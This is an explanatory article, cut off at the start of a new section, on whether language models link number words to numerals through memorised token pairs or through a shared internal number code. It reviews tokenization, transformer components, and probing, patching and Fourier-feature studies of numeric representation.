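# How language models link numbers to number words, and what would show it

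## Counting in words and two ways to explain it

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Given "seven eight nine", it will usually continue with "ten". It will also continue "7 8 9" with "10", and "July August September" with "October". Small models can do this too. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) reports that Pythia-1.4B, an openly available model with 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), completes "If this is January, the next is" with "February".

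A model could get from "nine" to "ten" in two ways. It may have memorized that "ten" follows "nine", because training texts contain "nine ten" many times. Or it may turn "nine" into an internal state for the number, which "9" and "September" would also produce, then advance that state by one and turn the result back into a word. Both methods produce "ten", so watching a model count to twenty does little to show which one it uses. Most of the useful evidence comes from inside the network, and understanding it requires some technical terms.

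### The parts of a transformer

Transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, take in text as tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary, rather than as letters or words. A separate program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens beforehand. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, a compression method that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted for splitting words. The procedure starts from single characters, merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new symbol, and repeats this for a set number of merges. Common words such as "nine" and "ten" end up as single tokens, while rarer words remain split into several.

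"Twenty-one" also stays in pieces because most tokenizers split text at spaces and punctuation before merging anything, and no merge can cross a split. For the same reason, "New York" cannot be a single token in most vocabularies, as *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) explains. *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation* (Dagan, Synnaeve and Rozière, 2024) describes the splitting rules of GPT-2 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models. GPT-2's rule gives "twenty", "-" and "one", while GPT-4's lets a punctuation mark attach to the front of the next word, so "-one" can be a token.

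Numerals (numbers written in digits) follow different rules. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), the Qwen models and the early Llama models give every digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have one token for each numeral of up to three digits. So "21" is one token in some models and two in others, while "twenty-one" is two or three tokens in both kinds of model. The word "nine" is also usually a different token at the start of a text than after a space.

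A language model receives "nine" and "9" as two arbitrary entry numbers from a long list. Nothing in the input relates them, so if the model treats them as the same number anywhere, it has learned to do so.

Each token's entry number picks out one row of a big table called the embedding matrix. The row is a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and it is the starting value of the residual stream at that token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

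Two kinds of component write to the stream. One is the attention head, which moves information between tokens. One part of the head compares the current token's stream with the streams at all tokens so far and gives each a weight, which determines how strongly the head attends to it. Another part determines what the head writes, given those weights. The head's output at token i is the sum over tokens j, up to and including i, of a(i,j) · x(j) · W, where a(i,j) is the weight, x(j) is the stream at token j and W is the head's output-value matrix. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends and what it writes are separable, and much later work depends on this. For example, a head could attend from "nine" to that same token and write a vector that favours "ten". Gould and colleagues call heads that step along ordered lists in this way successor heads.

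The other component is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which sits after the attention heads in each layer and works on each token's stream separately. It consists of thousands of neurons, each with an input vector and an output vector. A neuron measures how well the stream matches its input vector, passes the result through a simple non-linear function, and adds its output vector, scaled by the function's output, to the stream.

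At the end, the unembedding matrix converts the last token's stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Since every component only ever adds to the stream, and since unembedding is linear, the logit for "ten" splits into a sum:

logit("ten") = contribution of the embedding + contributions of all heads + contributions of all MLP layers

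*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) derives this decomposition and uses it to measure each component's direct effect on a prediction. Because of layer normalisation, a rescaling step, the sum is exact only if one holds the scale fixed. The direct effect also leaves out how later components use a component's output, which may be most of why that component matters. Since the contributions add up, a memorised link and a number-based computation can both raise the score for "ten" in the same prediction.

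### Simple association

Simple association would mean that the model predicts the next token from the tokens in the text without representing a number in between. In the simplest case, the model stores which token tends to follow each token. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding, can do only this. Its prediction depends only on the current token, so at best it approximates how often each other token comes next. Larger models keep this direct path from embedding to unembedding, and it often stores pairs that general grammatical rules don't cover, such as "Barack" and "Obama".

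An MLP layer can hold the same kind of table. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a construction from earlier work in which one matrix stands in for the MLP. If the vectors of different tokens are nearly at right angles, the matrix can map the vector of a token v to the sum, over all tokens u, of log π(u|v) times the output vector of u, where π(u|v) is the frequency with which u follows v. For example, the fact that "ten" follows "nine" is stored as one term in the sum for "nine". Unembedding recovers log π(u|v) as the score of u, and softmax turns the scores back into the frequencies.

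Real models contain something of this sort. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched trained Pythia and GPT-2 models of up to about a billion parameters for a small subset of parameters that could reproduce bigram predictions, which depend on the current token alone. They set all other parameters to zero, except the embeddings and unembeddings, which they left unchanged. About 10 million parameters were enough, whatever the size of the model. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings gave a correlation of 0.959 with true bigram surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each next token is. The largest share of the subset was in the first MLP layer, and removing the subset severely damaged the full model. The search can to some extent create the subsets it is meant to find, since it also produced them in untrained, randomly initialised models, though with weaker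 correlations. The damage from removal is therefore the better reason to think that trained models rely on these parameters.

Stored pairs exist and take little room, but they are a poor explanation of counting on their own. In ordinary English, "nine" comes before "months", "years" or "hundred" much more often than before "ten", so a model using only a table of pairs would predict those words instead. To predict "ten", the model must also use something earlier in the text.

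A lookup triggered by several recent tokens would be enough to count in words. After "seven eight nine", "ten" is almost certain, and a model might store that whole pattern. Elhage and colleagues show how a single attention head stores three-token patterns, which they call skip-trigrams. The head looks back from the current token to an earlier one and raises the score of a third. The storage is imperfect because one table determines where the head looks and another determines which tokens it promotes, and the second depends only on the earlier token. A head that has learned "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also promote "keep … in bay".

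The same flaw would appear in counting. If a head stored "eight nine" → "ten" for counting up and "eight seven" → "six" for counting down, and looked back at "eight" both times, its output would depend only on "eight". It would therefore promote both "ten" and "six" in either case, and another component would have to use the direction of the count to choose between them.

MLP neurons can respond to longer patterns. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model and gave graduate students the 25 text openings that activated each one most. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. The openings for neurons in lower layers often shared a last word, while those for neurons in higher layers more often shared a topic. One neuron responded to text about a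 period of time that ended in "a", and its output vector favoured "while". This is close to a textbook lookup, where a pattern goes in and a next word comes out. But the neurons act together, and in at least 68% of the examples a layer's combined top prediction differed from the top prediction of every one of its neurons.

In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) measured how often lookups in the training text could match a model's predictions. Each lookup rule keeps, drops or treats as a wildcard each of up to seven recent tokens, then counts what came next in the training text. After "seven eight nine", the most direct rule estimates the probability of "ten" by dividing the count of "seven eight nine ten" by the count of "seven eight nine" followed by any token. The best-fitting rule agreed with the model's top prediction in 79% of cases for models trained on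 simple children's stories and 68% for models trained on Wikipedia.

Those figures are impressive, but they show little about how the model works. Nguyen selects the best rule for each text by comparing the rules with the model's own output, and calls the result descriptive rather than explanatory. The distinction matters for counting because the training text and arithmetic give the same answer, so a model that really did add one to nine would also agree perfectly with the four-word rule.

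The last form of simple association needs no stored facts about number words. If "nine ten" appears near the beginning of a text and "nine" appears again later, the model can copy the "ten" that followed it the first time. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, call this induction and write it [A][B] … [A] → [B]. In small models, two attention heads in different layers carry it out. The earlier head copies some information about each token into the token after it. The later one, the induction head, uses that information to attend to the token just after the previous "nine" and raises that token's score. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) calls the two operations prefix matching and copying.

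Olsson and colleagues describe induction as a process that works whatever A and B are, rather than a memorised table, and they test for it with repeated sequences of random tokens. It would continue "nine" with "purple" if "purple" had followed "nine" earlier in the text. It belongs with simple association because it doesn't use numbers. It is also the easiest form for an experimenter to exclude, since a bare "seven eight nine" has no earlier "nine" to copy from. A prompt with worked examples may contain an earlier "nine", so it doesn't rule out induction in the same way.

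### A shared number code

The rival explanation has three steps. First, the model converts a token into a shared number code, an internal state that is the same for "nine", "9" and other expressions of nine. Then it applies "next", which changes the state for nine into the state for ten. Finally, it writes out the new state in the right format (numeral, number word, ordinal word such as "ninth", month name, or word in another language).

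Under the definition, a model has a code for a number only if different expressions of that number produce the same state and later computation uses that state. If "nine" and "9" have similar vectors somewhere in the network but nothing downstream depends on the similarity, the similarity doesn't count as a code.

The residual stream cannot be entirely the same for "nine" and "9", because the model could not then write "ten" after one and "10" after the other. The stream must carry the format as well as the number, in a part that "next" does not change. Gould and colleagues write a token's state as a sum of two vectors, one for its place in a list and one for which list it is. Lan, Torr and Barez (*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, 2023) likewise suppose that "one" and "Jan" both map to 1.

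Writing a number in words is harder when it takes several tokens. "Ten" takes one token, but "twenty-two" takes two or three, so the model has to output "twenty" first and still have the "two" available a token or two later. A model might represent the number correctly and still rely on word-by-word memory to spell it out.

The shared-code account doesn't require arithmetic. "Next" could be a small lookup table from the state for one to the state for two, from two to three, and so on, and the model would still have a shared number code. The two explanations differ in whether the links connect individual tokens or states that several formats share.

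The shared state might represent position, which is an item's place in an ordered list, or magnitude, which is how large a number is. March has a position because it is the third month, but it has no magnitude. It is not a larger amount than February, and adding March to itself does not give June. Nine has both position and magnitude. It is three times three, and it is closer to ten than to two.

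Counting from one hides the difference between a word's position in the list and its magnitude, because the third number word is also the word for three. In "ten, twenty, thirty", the third word means thirty. Position and magnitude also differ where a list starts over. The number after twelve is thirteen, but the month after December is January. So when researchers find a code that number words share with month names, they have found a code for position. It may also carry magnitude, but a comparison with months can't show that, because month names don't stand for amounts. Evidence for magnitude has to come from tasks where the amount matters, such as adding two numbers or judging which is larger.

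Few people who have studied these networks would expect either explanation to be entirely right, and a model could combine the two in several ways. It might convert "nine" to the state for "9", look up the stored pair "9" and "10", and convert "10" back to "ten", so that number words rely on the pairs stored for numerals. It might use stored word pairs from "one" to "twenty" and a number code beyond that, where the words are rarer and split into several tokens. Or it might use both methods at once and add their scores.

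Induction also has a hybrid form. Olsson and colleagues argue that large models have a "fuzzy" version, in which the earlier A and B need only resemble the present ones. If "9 10" appeared earlier in the text, a model could then continue "nine" with "ten". The copying would be ordinary induction, but it would work only if the model already treated "9" and "nine" as alike, which is half of what the shared code is meant to explain.

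### A toy count of the links

Whether a shared code saves space in a model depends on how many uses the code has, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose a model has to count upwards in three lists of twelve items: the numerals 1 to 12, the number words "one" to "twelve", and the months. The lists don't wrap around, so December has no successor. Association needs one stored link for each item that has a successor, which makes 11 per list and 33 altogether. A shared code needs 36 links to read each item into its state, 11 steps between the twelve states, and 36 links to write the states back as items, which makes 83. Association therefore needs far fewer links when the only job is counting upwards.

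The shared code can need fewer links than association when several operations use the same links. Suppose the model must also give the previous item, the item two places on and so forth, and each operation takes roughly eleven links per list. For k operations, association needs 33k links, while the shared code needs 72 + 11k, because every operation uses the same 72 links for reading and writing.

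| Operations (k) | Simple association (33k) | Shared number code (72 + 11k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 83 |
| 2 | 66 | 94 |
| 3 | 99 | 105 |
| 4 | 132 | 116 |
| 5 | 165 | 127 |

For m lists of n items, the shared code is more efficient when the number of operations, k, exceeds 2mn / ((m − 1)(n − 1)). With twelve items per list, that means at least five operations for two lists and at least three for ten. With only one list, the shared code is never more efficient.

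This comparison is an illustration, not something found in a network, and the result depends heavily on what is counted. If the model must also translate between formats ("9" to "nine", "March" to "3"), association needs another 72 links, twelve for each of the six directions. The shared code needs no extra links, since it can already read one format and write another, so it needs fewer in total from the first operation onwards. Real networks, however, are not penalised for each link. Chang and Bergen's 10 million parameters reproduce next-token statistics for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, and 33 extra pairs would add very little to that. The comparison does show that training on counting alone would put little pressure on a model to form a number code. Any such pressure comes from the other things people do with numbers in text.

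### Where a representation came from and what the model does with it

"Association" has a second sense that is often confused with the first. People also say that a model's representation of numbers is "just associations" when they mean that it came from word statistics, meaning which words tend to appear near each other in the training text. That is a claim about where the representation came from, while simple association is a claim about how the model gets from input to output when it runs. A representation learned entirely from word statistics could still be a shared number code if the model converts numbers from several formats into it and computes with it. Language models are first trained to predict text, so we should expect a statistical origin under either explanation.

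In many language models the vectors for the twelve months form a circle, and word statistics alone can produce this pattern. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found the same circle in word2vec-type models, which are only lists of vectors fitted to how often words occur near each other. These models have no mechanism for computing the next month, so the circle alone doesn't show that a language model uses it for calendar arithmetic.

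In their explanation, how often two months occur together in text, allowing for how common each one is, depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. In a twelve-by-twelve table of these values, each row is therefore the row above it shifted along by one. Word-embedding models learn the strongest patterns in such a table (its leading eigenvectors), and for a table with this symmetry the patterns are always sine and cosine waves. The strongest pair of waves puts month i at the point (cos 2πi/12, sin 2πi/12), so the twelve months lie on a circle. A list that doesn't wrap around, such as historical years, gives an open curve with ripples.

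When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months appear together, the months still formed a circle in models whose vectors had a moderate number of dimensions. They attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the time of year, each of which carries some information about where a month belongs. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) has since extended the mathematics to other kinds of symmetry, with the months' circle as a special case.

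Large models may still use the circle. Karkada and colleagues cite work suggesting that circular representations may help a model answer questions such as what comes five months after November. Their result means only that we can't infer what a model computes from the circular shape alone.

Many models' vectors for numerals contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and researchers have often read these as signs that the model has learned some structure of arithmetic. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same periods in every system they examined. They also found them without using a model, by counting how often each numeral from 0 to 999 occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

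Fu and colleagues then trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same text. They tested each with a probe, a simple classifier used to predict a quantity from a network's internal vectors. Here the quantity was the remainder when a number is divided by 2, 5 or 10. For division by 10, where the remainder is the last digit, the probe scored 85 on a transformer's vectors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. It scored at chance on the vectors of an LSTM, an older type of network, even though the LSTM had the stronger ten-number pattern. The LSTM's vectors for 3, 13 and 23 differed so much, and in such directions, that they overlapped with the vectors for numbers ending in other digits.

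In another run, the researchers replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random, preserving only how often each number appeared overall. The transformer trained on this text still developed the periodic patterns, but the probe could no longer decode anything from them.

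## Reading numeric value from activations

Looking for a number code with a probe like the one in that last experiment takes little compute, since only the small probe is trained and the network stays unchanged. If a simple probe can recover fourteen from the residual stream at "14", the stream contains the number in an accessible form. Researchers have done this with many models but have reached different conclusions about what form the number takes, partly because each kind of probe can find only the form it is designed to detect.

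### Training and scoring a linear probe

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave three open models (two sizes of LLaMA-2, and Mistral-7B) 9,000 questions such as "What is the sum of 5678 and 1234?". The numbers had two to ten digits, with 1,000 questions for each length. At every layer, the researchers saved the residual stream h at the last digit of the first number, x. Their linear probe multiplies each entry of h by a weight and adds up the results:

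predicted log₂ x = h · w + b

The probe predicts the logarithm because the numbers run from 10 to nearly ten billion, and errors on the largest would otherwise swamp the rest. Training finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σ (log₂ x − h · w − b)² + λ‖w‖²

where the sum runs over the 80% of questions used for training. With thousands of weights, a probe can fit its training examples by accident. The second term penalises large weights to make this harder, a method called ridge regression. The scores that matter come from questions the probe has never seen.

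The usual score for a probe is R², which is one minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, one that always guesses the average scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below zero. Zhu and colleagues found that probes at every layer had very high R² but came within 1% of the true number less than half the time.

Both results can be true because the numbers span a wide range. A probe that detected only how many digits a number has, and always predicted the average logarithm for that length, would by a rough calculation score an R² of about 0.99 on these questions, but it couldn't distinguish 1,500 from 9,000. The probe on the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B comes fairly close to this, with predictions that fall into horizontal bands, one for each number length. By layer 10 the predictions follow the true values closely, and in late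 layers they become noisy again.

Zhu and colleagues also tried a probe with a hidden layer of 256 neurons, which can also fit curves. It did no better, so a slightly more flexible probe of the same kind can't recover the missing precision.

### A line or a logarithmic line

The word "linearly" in that paper's title describes how the probe reads the number. The probe reads the number's logarithm, so the result does not establish how the model spaces numbers.

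AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, examined how numbers are spaced in activations. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, without using the numbers' true values. They took groups of numbers near successive powers of ten, projected their activations onto the top direction, and measured how the gaps between groups grew. Each gap would be ten times the previous one on an evenly spaced number line, and the same size (a ratio of 1) on a logarithmic one. They found ratios of 0.83 in LLaMA-2-7B and 1.05 in Mistral-7B, both close to logarithmic.

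They then used partial least squares, which does receive the true values and looks for a direction that tracks them. On the same two models, this gave ratios of 2.62 and about 15, the latter with a wide margin of error. An activation vector has thousands of dimensions, so a method given the true values can pick a direction along which the numbers are more evenly spaced than along the most prominent one.

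Some of the ordering may also come from the length of the written number. As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues ran PCA on strings of random letters, which don't stand for any amount. They matched the strings in length to the numbers and scored them as if they were base-26 numerals. In LLaMA-2-7B the letter strings were poorly ordered, with a rank correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.97 for numbers. In Mistral-7B the correlation was 0.89 for letter strings and 0.96 for numbers.

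*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) shows the logarithmic pattern more clearly. It measured the distance between activations for every pair among 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In the best layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the difference between two numbers' logarithms explained 83–88% of the variation in distance, while the ordinary difference explained 14–32%. Cacioli argues that linear probes still succeed because a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short stretches.

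A companion study, *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026), found an irregularity in this curve. In six models, the distances fit better with a fixed extra gap for pairs of numbers that straddle 10, where numerals gain a digit. The effect was larger at 100 and absent at 15. Llama 3 has single tokens for both "9" and "10", so a change in the number of tokens can't be the whole cause. The result complicates the case for a shared code, because the spelling has no comparable change between "nine" and "ten". If numerals and number words share a state, either that state lacks the extra gap or the gap arises for words because the model converts them into numerals.

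### Separate digits

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) began with models' mistakes. When Llama 3 8B adds seven numbers, most of its wrong answers are off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the correct answer is 833, it is more likely to write 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. A model that added amounts on a number line and misread the result slightly should write 831 or 834 more often.

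They therefore trained a separate probe for each digit. Since 9 and 0 are neighbours when counting rolls over, each probe predicts a point on a circle, with digit t at

(cos 2πt/10, sin 2πt/10)

For 375, three probes predict the points that represent the digits 3, 7 and 5. Levy and Geva trained the probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. Averaged over all but the first few layers, the probes got every digit right for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. When they wrote the numbers in other bases and trained probes for those digits, accuracy was mostly below 20%. Llama 3 has one token for each numeral up to 999, so the model does not receive the digits of these numerals separately.

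They also tried a probe that placed all 2,000 numbers on a single circle, but it was right less than 1% of the time. This was a much harder test than placing digits on a circle, because neighbouring numbers are only 0.18 degrees apart, while neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart. The failure shows that the whole value isn't available to that precision, though a rougher value could be.

The digit probes also worked on number words, which they were not trained on. For "zero" to "fifty" in Llama 3 8B, accuracy peaked at 68.6% at layer 14. This is some evidence that words and numerals have similar internal representations by the middle of the network, though 68.6% is the best score among many layers.

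To test whether the model uses these circles, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle at layer 3. That should add five to the digit, modulo 10, so moving the tens digit of 375 should make the model answer 325. The model gave the exact intended answer 15% of the time for hundreds and units and 10% for tens, and around half of all answers came close. Shifting the activation along a linear probe's direction produced the exact intended answer less than 1% of the time.

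The circles affect the output far more precisely than the line does, but most attempts still missed. The researchers also had to amplify the flipped components 19-fold, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. They suggest that the model may also represent the number in other forms, or that some of the information has already moved to later tokens by layer 3.

### Fourier features

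The circle for the units digit is one example of a Fourier feature, which represents a number by its position in a repeating cycle. For a cycle of period T, the number n becomes the point

(cos 2πn/T, sin 2πn/T)

The position of 14 on each circle comes from its remainder after division by the period. That remainder, divided by the period, is the fraction of a full turn. For period 2, the remainder is 0, so 14 is at 0°, the point (1, 0). For period 5, the remainder is 4, so 14 is four fifths of a turn around, at 288°, the point (0.31, −0.95). For period 10, the remainder is also 4, but this is four tenths of a turn, so 14 is at 144°, the point (−0.81, 0.59).

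| Number | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0° | 288° | 144° | 14.4° |
| 9 | 180° | 288° | 324° | 32.4° |
| 14 | 0° | 288° | 144° | 50.4° |

The numbers 4 and 14 have the same angle in each of the first three columns, as do any two numbers that differ by ten, because ten is a multiple of 2, 5 and 10. Together these periods give only the last digit. To separate 4 from 14, the model needs a longer cycle, such as 100, or a rough estimate of the number's size. For example, if a line places the number between 10 and 19, a last digit of 4 means it is 14.

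Period 10 alone determines the last digit, so periods 2 and 5 are redundant in exact arithmetic. They could still help when activations are noisy, because they place consecutive numbers farther apart. For example, 4 and 5 are 36 degrees apart on the period-10 circle, 72 degrees on the period-5 circle and 180 degrees on the period-2 circle.

Cycles would also suit counting. Adding one turns the ten-cycle by 36 degrees whether the number is 4 or 14, so the same rotation could mean "next" for every number. But as with the months' circle, the cycles alone don't show that a model counts this way.

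Researchers usually find the periods with a Fourier transform. If e(n) is the embedding of the numeral n, and there are N numerals, they calculate

F = (1/√N) Σ e(n) · exp(−2πin/T)

for each period T, where i is the square root of −1. A large F, called a spike, means that the embeddings contain a pattern repeating every T numbers. These are the spikes that Fu and colleagues found even in raw counts of how often each numeral occurs.

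Fu and colleagues also proved that a spike is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to recover remainders. Their proof uses a construction that, for last digits, writes each number as r + 10m, so that 14 has r = 4 and m = 1, and places it on a line at position Ar + Bm. If A is 1 and B is 0.01, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 sit at 4, 4.01 and 4.02, and a probe can easily separate them from numbers ending in 5. If B is 1 instead, 14 moves to 5, the same position as the number 5. The average positions for consecutive last digits are still the same distance apart, so the spike is just as large, but the groups now overlap.

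Whether the groups separate in a real model depends on its training text and architecture. When Fu and colleagues swapped number sequences between texts, cutting the link between numbers and the words around them, a transformer's score for last digits fell from 85 to 29. Allowing at most one number in each training sequence lowered it to 45. Adding residual connections to the LSTM, so that its layers add to a running vector as a transformer's do, fixed its failure. Even in the best transformer, though, scores for remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9 stayed near chance, so these embeddings separate numbers by remainder only where decimal notation makes that easy.

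In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case that language models share a wave-like representation of numbers. They compared the numeral embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found that all shared the same 63 strongest frequencies. The agreement is perfect partly because the researchers chose 63 as the largest count at which it held. But the embeddings of random word pieces agreed much less, and distances between numerals also matched better across models than distances between other tokens.

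Their probe builds the waves in. For every n from 0 to 999, it calculates

score(n) = Σₖ aₖ sin(φₖ + fₖn) · (wₖ · h)

and answers with the n that scores highest. Training sets the frequency fₖ, phase φₖ and amplitude aₖ of each wave, as well as the weights wₖ that read the activation h. Because the waves cover every n, the probe can recognise 14 without having seen it in training.

Štefánik and colleagues tested the probe on recipes, medical codes, legal dates and arithmetic problems, always using numbers it hadn't been trained on. Across six models, it was over 90% accurate at most layers, with lower accuracy mainly at the first and last. A probe trained on one middle layer usually worked on the others too. Probes trained only on artificial arithmetic prompts failed on natural text, but those trained on natural text worked on both. This is a good reason to be cautious about the many probing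 results that come from a single template.

The method also worked on long numerals that a model reads in several pieces. At the last piece, the probe recovered the piece just before it with 99% accuracy in a one-billion-parameter Llama, but accuracy dropped sharply for numbers longer than three pieces. The tuned lens, a general-purpose tool that translates intermediate states into token predictions, recovered earlier pieces at most about half the time. A researcher relying on it would have concluded that the model mostly discards those earlier pieces.

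### Numbers in ordinary text

Linear probes recover numbers less accurately outside templated text. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026), linear probes predicted the logarithms of numbers in questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?". On held-out questions, the best layer of Mistral-7B gave an R² above 0.998 and a median error of 2.3%. On numbers in arXiv papers, the best layer gave an R² of 0.51 and a median error of 19%. Since half of the arXiv predictions were within 19% of the true number, a minority of large misses presumably accounts for much of the low R².

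Even on the artificial questions, the probes depended on notation. One trained on ordinary decimals scored only 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation scored 0.34 on decimals. A probe trained on both did very well on both. This shows that numeric value can be read from a single direction for both notations, but it does not show that the model represents 570 and 5.7 × 10² identically. The same limitation would apply to a probe trained on both numerals and number words.

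Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, found even less order. They took numbers from 5,000 samples of web text and labelled each with its order of magnitude (0 for 1 to 9, 1 for 10 to 99, and so on up to 8). In two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B, linear probes reached an R² of 0.54 to 0.69 on new examples but above 0.93 on their training examples, a sign of heavy overfitting.

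The researchers then averaged the activations for each label and ran PCA on the nine averages. If magnitude formed a line, one component would capture nearly all the variation between the averages, as it did for table columns. Instead, it took four or five of the eight possible components to capture 90% of the variation, and the averages did not follow a clear order.

For the Gemma models, Bassi and Tomar also used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Features often have a recognisable meaning. Among the 20 features that varied most with magnitude at each layer tested, 6 to 12 responded strongly to particular magnitudes, but none rose or fell steadily with it. Features could also represent a line if each covered one stretch of it, but the responses were erratic and didn't show this pattern.

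These results don't necessarily conflict with a code that a probe can read with over 90% accuracy, because the two kinds of study measured different things. An order-of-magnitude label puts 10 and 99 in the same class and 9 and 10 in different ones. Averaging over a class also erases the waves, because the numbers from 10 to 99 contain each last digit equally often, so their points on the ten-cycle average to zero. In real text, the points would still largely cancel. Bassi and Tomar could therefore have found no trace of the short cycles in their averages even if every number had a perfect set of them.

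Context probably explains much of the rest. In web text, single digits often count things, while many four-digit numbers are years, so the average activations for the two groups will differ in much more than numeric size. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers with different roles in scientific papers may occupy different parts of the activation space. Cacioli got a clean logarithmic curve by placing every number in the same five sentences and averaging, which removes most of this variation.

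A number may also account for only a small part of the activation. In *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*, Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026) recovered numbers from embeddings with an R² of at least 0.95, although principal components explained less than 40% of the embeddings' variance. PCA finds the directions of greatest variance, but a probe can recover a number from directions that vary much less.

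The findings would be consistent if a model encoded a number's rough logarithmic size and a set of digit cycles, but context changed the activations much more than either. A linear probe would then read the size well in a fixed template and poorly elsewhere. A wave probe could still recover the exact number, and PCA on order-of-magnitude averages would show no clear order. Nobody has tested this combination directly. A direct test would run all the methods on the same passages, with exact values as labels and with numbers that play the same role, such as prices. If magnitude still formed no orderly curve, the logarithmic line would look like a product of artificial prompts.

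### Readable values and used values

Zhu and colleagues provide the clearest example of a value that a probe can read but the model doesn't use. In "What is the sum of 5678 and 1234?", their probes could read the first number at every later token. They then copied activations into this run from a second run in which the first number was 9999. At most of the later tokens, this had almost no effect on the answer. Copying did affect the answer at the digits themselves in early layers and at the last token of the prompt in late layers.

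A probe can read the whole number 9999 from the activation at its final digit. Copying this activation over the one at the "8" in 5678 + 1234 made Mistral-7B answer 6913, which is 5679 + 1234. The copy changed only the last digit used in the addition, so the model did not add the whole value that the probe could read.

The same paper tested whether the probe's direction affects the answer. Adding that direction to the residual stream across six middle layers raised the model's answer in 73% of cases. However, any larger number counted as a success, and in one example the answer went from 6455 to 12515. This shows that the direction influences the answer, but falls far short of showing that it encodes exact values.

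A model can also fail at a task when the relevant information can be read from its activations. Yuchi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on Llama-2-7B's activations to tell which of two numbers in different notations was larger, and it was right 98% of the time. The model itself was right 51% of the time, which is about chance, and almost always chose the second number. The classifier might have made part of the comparison itself, since subtracting one readable logarithm from another is a linear operation. But when the numbers were close, it was more accurate than comparing separately read values, which suggests that at least some of the models had made the comparison internally. The result predates the strongest current models, and even GPT-4.1 got 94% of these questions right.

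Štefánik and colleagues found something similar in multiplication. When Llama 3.2 3B gave a wrong answer, their probe could read the right one at some layer in 26% of cases. Steering activations towards the correct answer fixed up to 30% of multiplication errors across three models. The experimenters had to supply the correct answer and choose the best steering strength for each layer, so the steering result is evidence that later layers can read the waves, but weaker evidence of how often they do so unaided.

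The layer that encodes magnitude most clearly may not be the one that most affects the model's answer. Cacioli pushed activations along a magnitude direction while Llama-3-8B-Instruct compared quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". At layer 5, where the logarithmic pattern was fairly weak, this shifted the answer about four times as much as pushing in random directions. At layer 23, where the pattern was strongest, it had barely more effect than a random push. However, the test covered only one direction per layer, and many directions fit the data perfectly when there are 26 numbers and 4,096 dimensions. The late layers may therefore use magnitude in a way the test missed.

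The evidence that language models use Fourier features varies between models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that changing the phases identified by probes trained on addition also steers a Llama model's answers to calendar questions. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) found a set of 22 directions that control the answers to sums, then changed only the 11 that best matched Fourier features. Those 11 recovered 84% of the full effect in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 23% in Gemma4-12B, a newer model that also accepts images.

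## Comparing numerals with number words

Almost all of these experiments used only numerals. The shared-code explanation covers both "nine" and "9", so a test of it has to give the model the same numbers in both formats.

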